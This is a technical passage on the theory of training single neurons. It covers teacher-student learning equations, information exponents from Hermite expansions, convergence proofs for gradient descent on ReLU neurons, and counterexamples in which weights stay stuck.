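The slope helps too. It is g′(s) = √(2/π)e^(−s²/2), and multiplying a Gaussian density by this factor produces another Gaussian density, apart from a constant. Take the term E[g′(s) t g(t)] from the equation for R. The slope contributes a constant √(2/π)/√(1 + Q) and reduces the variance of t from 1 to τ = 1 − R²/(1 + Q). Integrating by parts, the average of t g(t) with this variance is τ√(2/π)/√(1 + τ). The product of the two is the first term below, and the same steps give the second:

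dR/dα = (2η/(π(1 + Q))) × [(1 + Q − R²)/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − R/√(1 + 2Q)].

The equation for the squared length is

dQ/dα = (4η/(π(1 + Q))) × [R/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − Q/√(1 + 2Q)] + η²E[δ²],

with

E[δ²] = (4/(π²√(1 + 2Q))) × [arcsin((1 + 2Q − 2R²)/(2(1 + 2Q − R²))) + arcsin(Q/(1 + 3Q)) − 2 arcsin(R/√(2(1 + 3Q)(1 + 2Q − R²)))].

At R = Q = 1, every bracket is zero and training stops. The equations for a logistic neuron have the same form, but their averages have to be computed numerically.

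A student with random weights starts with almost no overlap. At R = 0, the first equation reduces to

dR/dα = √2 η/(π√(1 + Q)),

which is 0.40η when Q = 0.25. The overlap starts to rise immediately, at a rate that doesn't depend on d. Networks with several neurons behave differently and can stall for a long time on a plateau, which was Saad and Solla's main interest.

The ReLU also gives closed formulas. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, derived the averages, which for one neuron lead to

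dR/dα = η[1/4 − R/2 + arcsin(R/√Q)/(2π) + R√(Q − R²)/(2πQ)].

The overlap rises at the rate η/4 when R = 0. Straat and Biehl started a student at R = 0 and Q = 0.25 with η = 0.1, and simulations with 1,000 inputs closely followed the predicted curves up to R = Q = 1. The η² term is much harder to calculate for a ReLU network with several neurons, and Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025) had to approximate it with a series in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*.

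### What the step size changes

Gradient flow on the population loss would give the same equations without the η² term, which is the effect of SGD's randomness that remains after averaging. Each update moves the weights along one random input, and in a space with very many dimensions almost all of that movement is perpendicular to the teacher's weight vector. These movements point in different directions and don't add up to a drift, but each adds a little to the squared length of the student's weight vector.

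The effect is visible from the first examples. For an error-function student at R = 0 and Q = 0.25, the equation for Q gives

dQ/dα = −0.208η + 0.221η².

With η = 0.1 the weights at first get shorter, and with η = 2 they get longer.

Close to the teacher, the error w − v has one component along the teacher and d − 1 components at right angles to it. Linearizing the two equations shows that the component along the teacher shrinks at the rate 0.123η. The total squared size of the other components changes at the rate

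−(4/(√3π))η + (4/(√5π²))η² = −0.735η + 0.181η².

This is negative only if η is below π√(5/3), about 4.06. With a larger step size, the random pushes add more error than the gradient removes, so the student can't converge to the teacher even though the labels contain no noise.

Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* shows that the loss falls fastest when the step size η makes its two slowest contributions decay at the same rate. For one neuron this happens at η = 2.70, two thirds of the maximum, and the loss then falls by a factor of e for every 1.5 examples per input. With η = 0.1, the same drop takes 41 examples per input.

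For a ReLU neuron, Straat and Biehl found a maximum step size of 2. The corresponding rates are −η/2 along the teacher and −η + η²/2 at right angles to it, so convergence is fastest at η = 1. Citton and colleagues note that too large a step size makes the weights grow without limit in both ReLU and sigmoid networks. The error of a ReLU network then diverges, while that of a sigmoid network stays bounded because its outputs are bounded.

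In Rangriz's version of the equations, label noise with variance V adds a term equal to η²V times the average squared slope, so R = Q = 1 is no longer a resting point. For small η, the student ends up at a squared distance of about ηV/2 from the teacher. It can get closer only if the step size shrinks during training.

The equations also show how much saturation slows learning. If the teacher's weight vector has length ℓ instead of 1, the rate along the teacher becomes (2η/π)(1 + 2ℓ²)^(−3/2). When ℓ is large, the teacher is saturated on most inputs, so its outputs depend only weakly on ℓ. At ℓ = 10, the student corrects an error in length about 550 times more slowly than at ℓ = 1. West and Saad (1997), in *On-line learning with adaptive back-propagation in two-layer networks*, found that in networks with several neurons, the speed of the final stage falls with the same power of the teacher's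 length.

### Expanding the activation in Hermite polynomials

How fast the overlap grows early in training depends on the activation, and for some activations it grows extremely slowly. The cases are easiest to compare if the student's weights also have length 1, which SGD maintains by rescaling them after every step. The overlap m = w·v is then the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, and this one number describes the student.

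Hermite polynomials are to Gaussian inputs roughly what sines and cosines are to periodic signals. The first few, scaled so that each has an average square of 1, are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

Almost any activation is a sum σ(z) = c₀ + c₁h₁(z) + c₂h₂(z) + …, with coefficients cⱼ = E[σ(z)hⱼ(z)] for a standard Gaussian z. The polynomials have a convenient property. If s and t are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation m, the average of hᵢ(s)hⱼ(t) is mʲ when i = j and zero otherwise. All the cross terms in the square loss therefore vanish, leaving

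F(m) = Σ cⱼ²(1 − mʲ).

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines the information exponent k as the degree of the first nonzero term after the constant in this sum. So k = 1 if c₁ is not zero, k = 2 if c₁ is zero and c₂ is not, and so on.

Moving the weights down the gradient of F, and leaving out the randomness, gives

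dm/dα = η(1 − m²) Σ j cⱼ² mʲ⁻¹.

When m is small, the first nonzero term dominates, so

dm/dα ≈ A mᵏ⁻¹, with A = ηk cₖ².

This matters because the overlap starts out small. The squared overlaps of a random unit vector with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, and a random student has an overlap of about 1/√d. With 10,000 inputs, that is 0.01. If k = 1, the growth rate doesn't depend on m, so the small initial overlap doesn't slow it. If k = 4, the initial rate contains a factor of 0.01³, or one millionth.

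Starting from m₀ = 1/√d, the solutions are:

- for k = 1, m = m₀ + Aα, which reaches a fixed value such as 0.5 after a number of examples proportional to d;
- for k = 2, m = m₀e^(Aα), which takes about d log d examples;
- for k of 3 or more, 1/mᵏ⁻² = 1/m₀ᵏ⁻² − (k − 2)Aα, which stays close to its starting value until α is of order d^((k−2)/2).

About half of all randomly initialized students start with a negative overlap. If k = 1, the overlap rises through zero and keeps increasing. If the activation is even, the sign doesn't matter, because −v fits the labels as well as v does. If k is odd and at least 3, a student that starts with a negative overlap moves towards zero overlap and slows down there. Ben Arous and colleagues assume that the student starts with a positive overlap.

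### How many examples the search takes

The randomness of SGD makes the search longer when k is 3 or more. After αd examples, the random changes in m add up to about η√(α/d). They must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d, or they would hide the signal, so η can be at most about 1/√α. But a smaller step size slows the growth of m, which requires α of about d^((k−2)/2)/η. Together, these conditions give α of about dᵏ⁻², or dᵏ⁻¹ examples in total.

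Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these thresholds are nearly exact. With fewer examples than the table shows, the overlap stays close to zero throughout training. It approaches 1, given a suitable step size, if the number of examples exceeds the table's value by a factor that grows faster than log d for k = 2, or faster than (log d)² for k ≥ 3. The third column shows how long m takes to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 without randomness when A = 1.

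| k | Example | α without randomness | Examples needed | For d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, sigmoids, z³ | 0.49 | d | 10⁴ |
| 2 | z², absolute value of z | 3.9 | d log d | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 98 | d² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | z² exp(−z²) | 5,000 | d³ | 10¹² |

The last two columns leave out constant factors.

The functions z³ and z³ − 3z look similar, but the first takes about d examples to learn and the second about d². The cube equals √6h₃ + 3h₁, and subtracting 3z removes the entire linear part, from which the student would have learned the right direction.

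Once the overlap is no longer small, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for every k, so when k is at least 2 the search uses nearly all the data. Ben Arous and colleagues ran SGD with 3,000 inputs on z³ − 3z. From random starts, the search took up most of a run of 90 million examples, while from a start at m = 0.5 the student converged within 1.5 million.

The deterministic equations don't describe this search. If k is at least 2, an overlap of exactly zero never changes under them, and in the limit of infinitely many inputs a random start has exactly zero overlap. The physicists' method therefore predicts that the overlap stays at zero forever. Rangriz multiplied the overlap by √d to study its behavior near zero, and found that the rescaled overlap follows a stochastic differential equation, with randomness that doesn't average out.

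If the student's activation differs from the teacher's, each cⱼ² in the signal becomes the product of the two activations' jth coefficients. Ben Arous and colleagues show that if the first nonzero product is negative, the student does not find the teacher in any reasonable time. They also describe a pair of activations for which the signal is m² − m⁴. This is largest at m = 1/√2, so the student stops at an angle of 45 degrees to the teacher.

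A ReLU student with an error-function teacher does better. The ReLU is z/2 + |z|/2, so its only odd term is the linear one, while the error function has only odd terms. The linear term, c₁, is therefore the only one they share, so the loss decreases linearly with m. The student converges to the teacher's direction even though its outputs never match the labels.

### Why ReLU and sigmoid neurons are easy

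Every increasing activation has k = 1. The first coefficient is c₁ = E[zσ(z)], and pairing each positive z with −z turns it into

c₁ = ∫ z(σ(z) − σ(−z))φ(z) dz, from 0 to ∞,

where φ is the Gaussian density. If σ never decreases, σ(z) is at least σ(−z) for every positive z, so nothing in the integral is negative. The integral can be zero only if σ(z) and σ(−z) are equal almost everywhere, and a function that never decreases can manage that only by being constant. So c₁ is positive for every nonconstant activation that never decreases, including the ReLU with its flat half.

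Integration by parts shows that c₁ is also the average slope, E[σ′(z)]. It is 0.207 for the logistic function, 0.5 for the ReLU and 1/√π = 0.564 for the error function. The overlap initially grows at the rate ηc₁², so with the same step size a ReLU student starts about six times as fast as a logistic one.

The absolute value has no linear term because it is even. Its second coefficient is (E|z|³ − E|z|)/√2 = 0.564, so k = 2.

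The function z² exp(−z²), which has two equal bumps on either side of zero, is also even. Its second coefficient is proportional to the average of (z⁴ − z²)exp(−z²). The exponential factor turns the standard Gaussian density into one with variance 1/3. Under that density, z⁴ averages 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 and z² also averages 1/3, so the second coefficient is zero. The fourth is proportional to the average of z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 3z² under the same density, which is 5/9 − 2 + 1 = −4/9, so k = 4.

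This cancellation in z² exp(−az²) happens only when a = 1, and any other value of a gives k = 2. If a is very close to 1, the second coefficient is tiny, and at realistic values of d the search might still look like the k = 4 case. The exponent describes how the number of examples grows with d but leaves out the constant in front.

The same caution applies to increasing neurons. A ReLU with a bias of −3 has k = 1, but its average slope is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3, which is 0.00135. The bias makes the initial push about 140,000 times weaker.

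The result also depends on weighted sums of ordinary size. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) studies inputs of length 1, for which random weighted sums are only about 1/√d. Although a cubic activation is increasing, it is almost flat at that scale, and any method that uses inputs fixed in advance needs at least about d⁴ examples. If the student can instead choose inputs close to its own weight vector, where the cubic is steeper, SGD needs only about d³ examples for the search, and the information exponent no longer predicts its speed.

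A single-index model is a target that depends on the input only through one direction. With Gaussian inputs, ReLU and sigmoid neurons are the easy members of this family, and proofs that SGD learns them quickly don't carry over to the rest. Even simple functions can be among the harder members. The absolute value is one example. It is the sum of two ReLU neurons, ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), whose linear parts cancel, so a network of two easy neurons can be harder to learn than either neuron alone.

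### Ways around the information exponent

The thresholds of Ben Arous and colleagues apply to one-pass SGD on a sphere. Researchers have since asked how much depends on those details.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, dropped the requirement that the weights stay on a sphere. They proved that ordinary SGD, which never rescales its weights, needs at least about d^max(k−1, 1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a broad set of students. Their general method also covers deep networks with a linear first layer.

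The proof uses the fact that each step adds a multiple of a random input to the weights. If the multiples were independent of the inputs, the weights would take a random walk with no preferred direction, and their overlap with the teacher, relative to their length, would stay near 1/√d. The multiples do depend on the inputs, but Barzilai and Shamir show that the weights still behave much like a random walk as long as the average gradient is weak and the rare, extreme gradients don't dominate. Making the student more complex doesn't by itself avoid the long search.

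Changing the labels can. Suppose a teacher has the activation z³ − 3z, with k = 3, and every label is cubed before training. The labels now come from the activation (z³ − 3z)³, whose first coefficient is

E[z(z³ − 3z)³] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

This is not zero, so k falls from 3 to 1. According to *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (Wei, Damian and Lee, 2026), the smallest information exponent that any such transformation can achieve is the generative exponent, which Damian and colleagues introduced in 2024.

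No transformation of the labels makes the second coefficient of z² exp(−z²) nonzero. Raising the labels to the power j gives z²ʲ exp(−jz²), and the exponential factor turns the Gaussian density into one with variance 1/(2j + 1). For that variance, the averages of z²ʲ⁺² and z²ʲ are equal, so the second coefficient is zero for every power. It is therefore zero for every polynomial in the labels, and for every other transformation too, since polynomials can approximate any of them. The odd coefficients are zero because the function is even, and the generative exponent is 4.

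Reusing examples has an effect similar to transforming the labels. The first update on an example changes the student's weighted sum on that input by about ηδ, which depends on the label. When SGD reuses the example, the label affects the gradient through both the error and the slope at the shifted sum, and the product of the two is a nonlinear function of the label. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass stochastic gradient descent in multi-index models*, confirm earlier findings that when SGD reuses a training set of size proportional to d, the generative exponent, not the information exponent, determines whether it can find the teacher.

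Wei and colleagues leave the labels unchanged and average the weights over time. Their algorithm follows the gradient on a fixed training set, but adds so much noise that the weights wander over the whole sphere and their overlap with the teacher stays near zero. The gradient still biases the weights very slightly towards the teacher, and a long enough average reveals this bias. For even k, the pulls towards v and −v cancel, so the algorithm instead averages the matrix wwᵀ and takes its leading eigenvector.

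This needs about d^⌈k/2⌉ examples, where the brackets mean rounding up. For k = 4 and 10,000 inputs, that is 10⁸ instead of 10¹². For k = 3, the number is no smaller unless ordinary SGD continues from the average, which reduces it to d^(k/2). The wandering has to last for a time that grows at least as fast as dᵏ, so the method takes more computing time. The result doesn't contradict Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound, which applies to the weights themselves, not their average, when training uses fresh examples and no added noise.

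Reusing data helps little for an increasing neuron, since k is already 1 and even estimating the mean of a Gaussian vector accurately takes many more than d examples. It still changes how training unfolds, and two numbers are no longer enough to describe it. After the first pass, the weights depend on each example, so the student's weighted sum on an input it has seen before is not simply Gaussian with variance Q.

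Fan and Wang derived the equations that replace the two for R and Q when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Their equations follow the weighted sum on a typical training example and include a memory of SGD's earlier visits to that example, which occur at random times as a Poisson process. The equations reduce to those of Saad and Solla if the training set is much larger than the number of inputs, and to gradient flow on the empirical loss if the step size is very small. Between these extremes, SGD can end in a different local minimum from gradient flow, with a different error on new data. The equations predicted this difference well in simulations.

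## How gradient descent finds a ReLU neuron, from 2017

In 2017, theorists published several proofs that gradient descent can train a ReLU neuron. Most assume standard Gaussian inputs, and all assume that a teacher generates the labels without noise. With Gaussian inputs, two short equations describe the whole course of training.

### The gradient with Gaussian inputs

The student has weights w, the teacher has weights v of length 1, and neither has a bias. Since the ReLU's slope is 1 on active inputs and 0 on the rest, the population gradient is

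∇F(w) = E[(w·x)x 1(w·x > 0)] − E[(v·x)x 1(w·x > 0 and v·x > 0)],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The first average is ½w. The inputs x and −x are equally likely, exactly one of them activates the student, and (w·x)x is the same for both. The average of (w·x)x over all inputs is w, so counting inactive inputs as zero halves it.

The second average depends on the angle θ between w and v, measured in radians. Only the plane that contains both vectors matters, because the input's other components average out to zero. Within this plane, the inputs that activate both neurons fill a wedge of angle π − θ. Let ŵ = w/‖w‖ point along the first axis, so that v = (cos θ, sin θ), and let φ be the direction of the input. All directions are equally likely and the squared length in the plane averages 2, so the second average is

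(1/π) ∫ cos(φ − θ)(cos φ, sin φ) dφ, from φ = θ − π/2 to φ = π/2.

This equals (1/2π)[sin θ ŵ + (π − θ)v], and the gradient is

∇F(w) = ½w − (1/2π)[sin θ ŵ + (π − θ)v].

Tian derived this formula in 2017. If the student points the same way as the teacher, it reduces to ½(w − v), which is half the gradient of a linear neuron because the ReLU is active on half of the inputs.

### Length and angle

Gradient flow moves w along −∇F. Two of the three terms in the gradient lie along w and can only change its length r. The third, (π − θ)v/(2π), pulls towards the teacher and also turns the student. Its component at right angles to w is (π − θ) sin θ/(2π), and dividing by r gives the speed of the turn:

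dθ/dt = −(π − θ) sin θ / (2πr),

dr/dt = −r/2 + [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (2π).

For small step sizes, these equations agree with Straat and Biehl's equation for the overlap (r cos θ in this notation).

The right-hand side of the first equation is never positive, so the angle never grows. It stays constant only at 0 and 180 degrees. A short weight vector turns faster than a long one because the same sideways movement rotates it further.

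At exactly 180 degrees, the second equation becomes dr/dt = −r/2 and the student shrinks straight towards the origin. No input activates both neurons, so the student is active only on inputs with the label 0, which all push its output towards zero. The loss approaches ¼, the loss of a neuron with zero weights.

Close to the teacher, the equations simplify to dθ/dt ≈ −θ/2 and d(r − 1)/dt ≈ −(r − 1)/2, so both errors shrink like e^(−t/2). The loss there is about ¼‖w − v‖², so it shrinks like e^(−t). Xu and Du proved that convergence is no longer exponential once the student has a second neuron.

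### One path in numbers

Suppose the student starts with length 1 at a right angle to the teacher, which is roughly what random weights give when there are many inputs. The angle initially decreases at a rate of 0.25 radians per unit of time, and the length at a rate of 0.34. With a step size of 0.1, one unit of time is ten steps of gradient descent.

| Time | Length | Angle | Distance to teacher | Loss |
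|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 72° | 1.06 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 49° | 0.76 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 30° | 0.51 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 17° | 0.33 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 6° | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 2° | 0.05 | 0.0006 |

The student's weight vector first gets shorter, because when it is at a right angle to the teacher's, half of the inputs that activate the student have the label 0. It grows again once it has turned far enough that most of those inputs have positive labels. Between times 6 and 8, the distance falls by a factor of about 2.7, which matches the exponential rate.

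The equations also have an exact solution. The cotangent of the angle grows at the rate q/(2π), where q = (π − θ)/(r sin θ), and substituting the two equations into the derivative of q gives dq/dt = q/2. From an initial length r₀ and angle θ₀, the angle therefore follows

cot θ = cot θ₀ + (π − θ₀)(e^(t/2) − 1)/(πr₀ sin θ₀).

For the path in the table, this is cot θ = ½(e^(t/2) − 1).

The solution shows that starting near the opposite direction does little harm. A student with length 1 that starts at 170 degrees reaches a right angle at time 5.9. On the way, its length falls to about 0.07 before growing again. If it starts at 179 degrees, it reaches a right angle at time 10.4. Starting ten times closer to the opposite direction adds only about 4.5 units of time, so the student fails only if it starts in exactly the opposite direction.

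### Starts close enough to the teacher

The published proofs track simpler quantities, some of which also work for other inputs. Tian tracked the distance between student and teacher and proved that under gradient flow it shrinks to zero from any start with ‖w − v‖ < 1. These starting points form a ball around the teacher with the origin on its surface, so the angle between student and teacher is always below 90 degrees inside the ball. Tian wrote the rate of change of the squared distance as a quadratic form in the lengths of the two weight vectors, and showed that this rate is negative everywhere in the ball except at the teacher.

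The argument can't include the origin, because the gradient is discontinuous there. The gradient tends to −½v as the student approaches the origin from the teacher's side, but to zero as it approaches from the opposite side.

Nobody knows in advance where the teacher's ball is, so Tian also asked how often a random start lands in it. If the starting weights are uniform over a ball around the origin with a radius of 1.1, and there are 100 inputs, the probability is less than 0.01%, because almost all the volume lies too far from the teacher. Much smaller starting weights are more likely to land in the teacher's ball, because its surface is almost flat near the origin and about half of all directions lead into it. Tian proved that a radius of at most ε√(2π/(d + 1)) gives a success probability of at least (1 − ε)/2. With 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, the radius is 0.025 and the probability is at least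 45%.

The missing half is a limit of the proof, since gradient descent can also converge from starts that Tian's theorem doesn't cover. The start in the table is outside the ball, at a distance of 1.41, but the student enters the ball at about time 1.2 and converges.

### Starting at exactly zero

Another way to avoid starting on the wrong side is to start at the origin. Soltanolkotabi (2017), in *Learning ReLUs via Gradient Descent*, proved that this works with a finite training set. At w = 0 every weighted sum is zero, and the ReLU has no definite slope at zero. If the software uses a slope of 1 there, every example counts as active and the gradient is the average of −yx. For Gaussian inputs, this average has expected value −½v, so the expected first step points straight at the teacher.

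With the loss defined as here, Soltanolkotabi's step size is 2, so the first step would take the student to the teacher if the average were perfect. On a finite sample, that step leaves an error within 3.5% of the teacher's length. After that, the gradient is close to ½(w − v), so another step of size 2 removes most of the remaining error. Soltanolkotabi proved that the error after τ steps is at most (½)^τ times the teacher's length, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

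The number of examples must exceed a constant times the number needed to recover the same weights from a linear neuron. Without knowledge of the teacher, that number is proportional to the number of inputs to the neuron. It can be much smaller if, for example, most of the teacher's weights are zero. To use such knowledge, the algorithm moves the weights after each step to the nearest point in a set of allowed weights, such as those whose absolute values have a sum no larger than the teacher's. The theorem assumes that this limit is known exactly.

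Yehudai and Shamir pointed out that the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, as some software does, the gradient at the origin is zero and the student's weights never change. Even a tiny random displacement from the origin changes the first step, because the gradient there depends on the direction of the weights. The result is therefore hard to extend to the random starts that engineers use. For other input distributions, the average of yx may not point in the direction of the teacher's weights.

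Averaging over Gaussian inputs does not make the loss convex. A NIPS reviewer of *Learning ReLUs via Gradient Descent* (2017) asked whether it might, which would have explained the result more simply. For weights w = sv on the line through the origin and the teacher v, the loss is (1 + s²)/4 when s is negative and (1 − s)²/4 when s is positive. Its slope drops from 0 to −½ as s increases through zero, and the slope of a convex function never decreases.

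### Inputs that are not Gaussian

In *When is a Convolutional Filter Easy To Learn?*, Du, Lee and Tian (2017) used only the definition of the ReLU instead of the Gaussian formula. They mainly studied a convolutional filter, a neuron that applies the same weights to many patches of an image and averages the outputs. With a single patch, it is an ordinary neuron.

They divide the inputs that activate the student into two regions, according to whether the teacher is active too. Let A be the average of xxᵀ over the region where both are active, and B the average over the region where only the student is, with all other inputs counting as zero. The gradient is then

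∇F(w) = A(w − v) + Bw.

In the first region the student's error is (w − v)·x, and in the second the label is 0, so the error is w·x.

What matters is the inner product of the gradient with w − v, because under gradient flow the squared distance to the teacher changes at the rate −2∇F(w)·(w − v). This inner product is

(w − v)ᵀA(w − v) + wᵀBw − vᵀBw.

The first two terms can't be negative, because A and B are averages of matrices of the form xxᵀ. The third, −vᵀBw, is the average of −(v·x)(w·x) over inputs with v·x ≤ 0 and w·x ≥ 0, so it can't be negative either. Gradient flow therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input distribution.

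Gradient descent can still stop before it reaches the teacher. Du and colleagues rule this out with two assumptions. The first is that, unless the two neurons point in exactly opposite directions, A is positive definite, meaning that the inputs that activate both neurons vary in every direction. The second is that the initial loss is lower than the loss at w = 0. Gradient descent with small enough steps only lowers the loss, so it can't end at the origin, and the only other point where the gradient vanishes is the teacher.

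The rate of convergence depends on the eigenvalues of A. If the initial distance to the teacher is below 1, the angle can't exceed the arcsine of that distance during training. Let γ be the smallest eigenvalue of A over all angles up to this limit. If η is small enough, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − ηγ/2. For Gaussian inputs, the smallest eigenvalue at angle θ is (π − θ − sin θ)/(2π), which is 0.5 when the neurons point the same way and 0.09 when they are at right angles. The permitted step size is also smaller at wide angles, which Du and colleagues took as a justification for training with a small step size first and a larger one later.

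In simulations by Du and colleagues, convergence was slower when inputs were concentrated around the teacher's direction and its opposite, as expected from the eigenvalues. They also trained a filter on images of handwritten digits, with labels from a fixed teacher filter. SGD often reached almost zero loss with weights that differed from the teacher's, and filters on the straight line between the learned filter and the teacher's had a similarly low loss. They suspected that the images vary in only some directions, so many filters give the same outputs on them. If so, the assumption about A fails, but the student still learns to produce the right outputs.

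Like Tian, they guarantee only about a 50% chance of success from a small random start. Repeated attempts can raise this chance. If each attempt has a 45% chance of success, ten independent attempts all fail only 0.25% of the time.

### A condition on the gradient

Du and colleagues left open which distributions have suitable eigenvalues. Yehudai and Shamir replaced the eigenvalue condition in 2020 with assumptions that are easier to check, and extended the result to other activations. They make one assumption about the inputs and one about the activation:

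- In every plane that contains v and a possible w, the projected inputs have a density of at least β at all points within a distance α of the origin.
- The activation never decreases, and its slope is at least γ for weighted sums between 0 and 2α.

The first assumption requires some inputs in every direction near the origin. A standard Gaussian satisfies it with the same α and β whatever the input dimension. The ReLU satisfies the second with γ = 1, and the usual sigmoids also satisfy it. Yehudai and Shamir built counterexamples to show that both the inputs and the activation need some restriction.

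Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the same inner product that Du and colleagues studied. If the student's length is at most 2 and its angle to the teacher is at most π − δ, then

∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ (α⁴βγ²/(8√2)) sin³(δ/4) ‖w − v‖².

When the inner product is positive, a small enough step of gradient descent brings the student closer to the teacher. The factor ‖w − v‖² makes the distance between them shrink exponentially.

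The proof begins with the fact that each input contributes

(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − v·x)

to the inner product. This is never negative when σ never decreases, the same fact that rules out spurious minima for sigmoids with realizable labels. The difficulty with a ReLU is that many contributions are zero. Since none is negative, Yehudai and Shamir can ignore all the inputs except those that activate both neurons and whose projections onto the plane of w and v lie within α of the origin. On these, the contribution is at least γ²(w·x − v·x)². In the plane, they fill a slice of a disc with an angle of at least δ, where the density is at least β. Integrating over two rectangles inside the slice gives the bound. As the student approaches the opposite direction, the slice closes and the bound falls to zero.

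The bound is simpler if the activation's slope is at least γ everywhere, as with a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative sums. Every input then contributes at least γ²(w·x − v·x)². Gradient descent with a small enough step size converges exponentially from any starting point, as long as the inputs vary in every direction and don't take extreme values too often.

### From half of all starts to nearly all

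To apply the theorem to a ReLU, Yehudai and Shamir had to show that the student stays away from the opposite direction throughout training. They did this in two ways, under different assumptions.

The first uses the same ball as Tian's proof. When ‖w − v‖ < 1, the length of w is below 2 and its angle to v is below 90 degrees, so the theorem applies. The distance then shrinks, so the student stays in the ball. If each starting weight is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, and τ is at most 1/(d√2), the student starts in the ball with probability at least ½ − τd/4 − 1.2^(−d). For 100 inputs and τ = 0.001, this bound is 47.5%. The result covers every distribution and activation that meets the two assumptions, but for gradient descent and SGD the inputs and slopes must also be bounded.

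One-pass SGD is harder to analyze because a single noisy step can take the student out of the ball. Yehudai and Shamir divide training into blocks of about 1/η steps. With a small enough step size, the student very probably stays in the ball during a block and ends the block closer to the teacher by a constant factor. Enough blocks bring the student as close as desired, but getting closer requires a smaller step size.

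The guaranteed rates are far below the true ones. For a ReLU with standard Gaussian inputs, the best choice of α is 2, where the density is 0.0215. Yehudai and Shamir's theorem guarantees that under gradient flow the squared distance shrinks at a rate of at least 0.0016. The true rate near the teacher is 1, about 600 times faster.

Their second approach raises the probability of success from about one half to almost 1, but only for a ReLU with spherically symmetric inputs, meaning that the distribution is the same after any rotation. They proved that the angle never increases in this case. Brutzkus and Globerson had already used a shrinking angle in 2017, for a simple convolutional network with Gaussian inputs.

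Yehudai and Shamir prove the result for spherically symmetric inputs by pairing each input with its mirror image, but it also follows from the Gaussian equations. Doubling an input doubles its error and the input factor in the gradient, so its contribution to the gradient quadruples but keeps the same direction. The gradient for any spherically symmetric distribution is therefore the Gaussian gradient times a constant, and the student follows the same path at a different speed.

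The length also has to stay above zero, because the angle is undefined at the origin. In the Gaussian equations, the length grows whenever r is below [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π, which is positive for every angle below 180 degrees. Since the angle can't increase, the student can't reach the origin.

A random start now only has to avoid the direction opposite the teacher's. If each weight is Gaussian with variance 1/d, the student's length is close to 1 and its direction is nearly perpendicular to the teacher's. With 100 inputs, the probability of an angle above 135 degrees is less than one in a billion. Yehudai and Shamir proved that gradient flow then converges exponentially, and that the probability of a bad start shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs.

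### When the angle grows

The angle between the student's and teacher's weights can increase if the inputs aren't centered on zero. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent with two Gaussian inputs of variance 1 whose mean was (0, 1). The teacher's weights were (1, 0), and the student started at (−1, 1), (−1, 0.5) or (−1, 0). The student reached the teacher every time, but the angle grew at first instead of falling steadily.

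The typical input (0, 1) shows why. The student starts at (−1, 1) and outputs 1 on this input, but the label is 0. Gradient descent corrects the error by lowering the second weight, which turns the student from 135 degrees towards (−1, 0), directly opposite the teacher.

With centered inputs, a student in that direction would shrink to the origin. Here, the average update at (−1, 0) is proportional to (0.5, −0.4), so the second weight keeps falling. The student moves past the direction opposite the teacher and reaches the teacher from the other side.

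The angle takes every value up to 180 degrees along the way, so a proof can't rely on keeping it within a safe range. Yehudai and Shamir left open the problem of proving that gradient descent succeeds with high probability for Gaussian inputs with a nonzero mean.

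## Inputs, activations and biases that make training fail, from 2020

Gradient descent on a ReLU neuron can fail even when a teacher neuron generates the labels without noise. The convergence proofs rule out such failures by restricting the inputs and the activation. In 2020, Yehudai and Shamir built counterexamples that show how training can fail without those restrictions. A year later, Vardi and colleagues found that adding a bias causes new failures, even on well-behaved inputs.

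### Inputs that leave weights stuck

The counterexample for the ReLU uses d equally likely inputs, one for each weight. Input i has sᵢ in position i and zeros elsewhere, where sᵢ is 1 or −1. The teacher's weights are vᵢ = sᵢ/√d, so its weight vector has length 1 and every label is 1/√d.

The student's weighted sum on input i is sᵢwᵢ, which gives the loss

F(w) = (1/(2d)) Σ (max(0, sᵢwᵢ) − 1/√d)².

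Each weight appears in only one term, so training splits into d separate problems. If sᵢwᵢ starts positive, gradient descent with a small enough step moves wᵢ to the teacher's value. If it starts negative, input i is inactive and no other input affects wᵢ, so the weight never changes and its term in the loss stays at 1/(2d²). If at least d/4 weights are stuck, the loss never falls below 1/(8d), although the teacher's loss is zero.

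The signs depend on how the student's weights are initialized. The sign sᵢ is 1 if the i-th weight is more likely to start out negative than positive, and −1 otherwise. Each weight then has at least a 50% chance of getting stuck. If the weights are drawn independently, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of fewer than d/4 getting stuck is at most exp(−2(d/4)²/d) = exp(−d/8). Yehudai and Shamir's theorem gives this bound as exp(−d/4), which is slightly too strong, but the conclusion is the same. With 100 inputs, the probability that fewer than 25 weights get stuck is less than 0.0004%.

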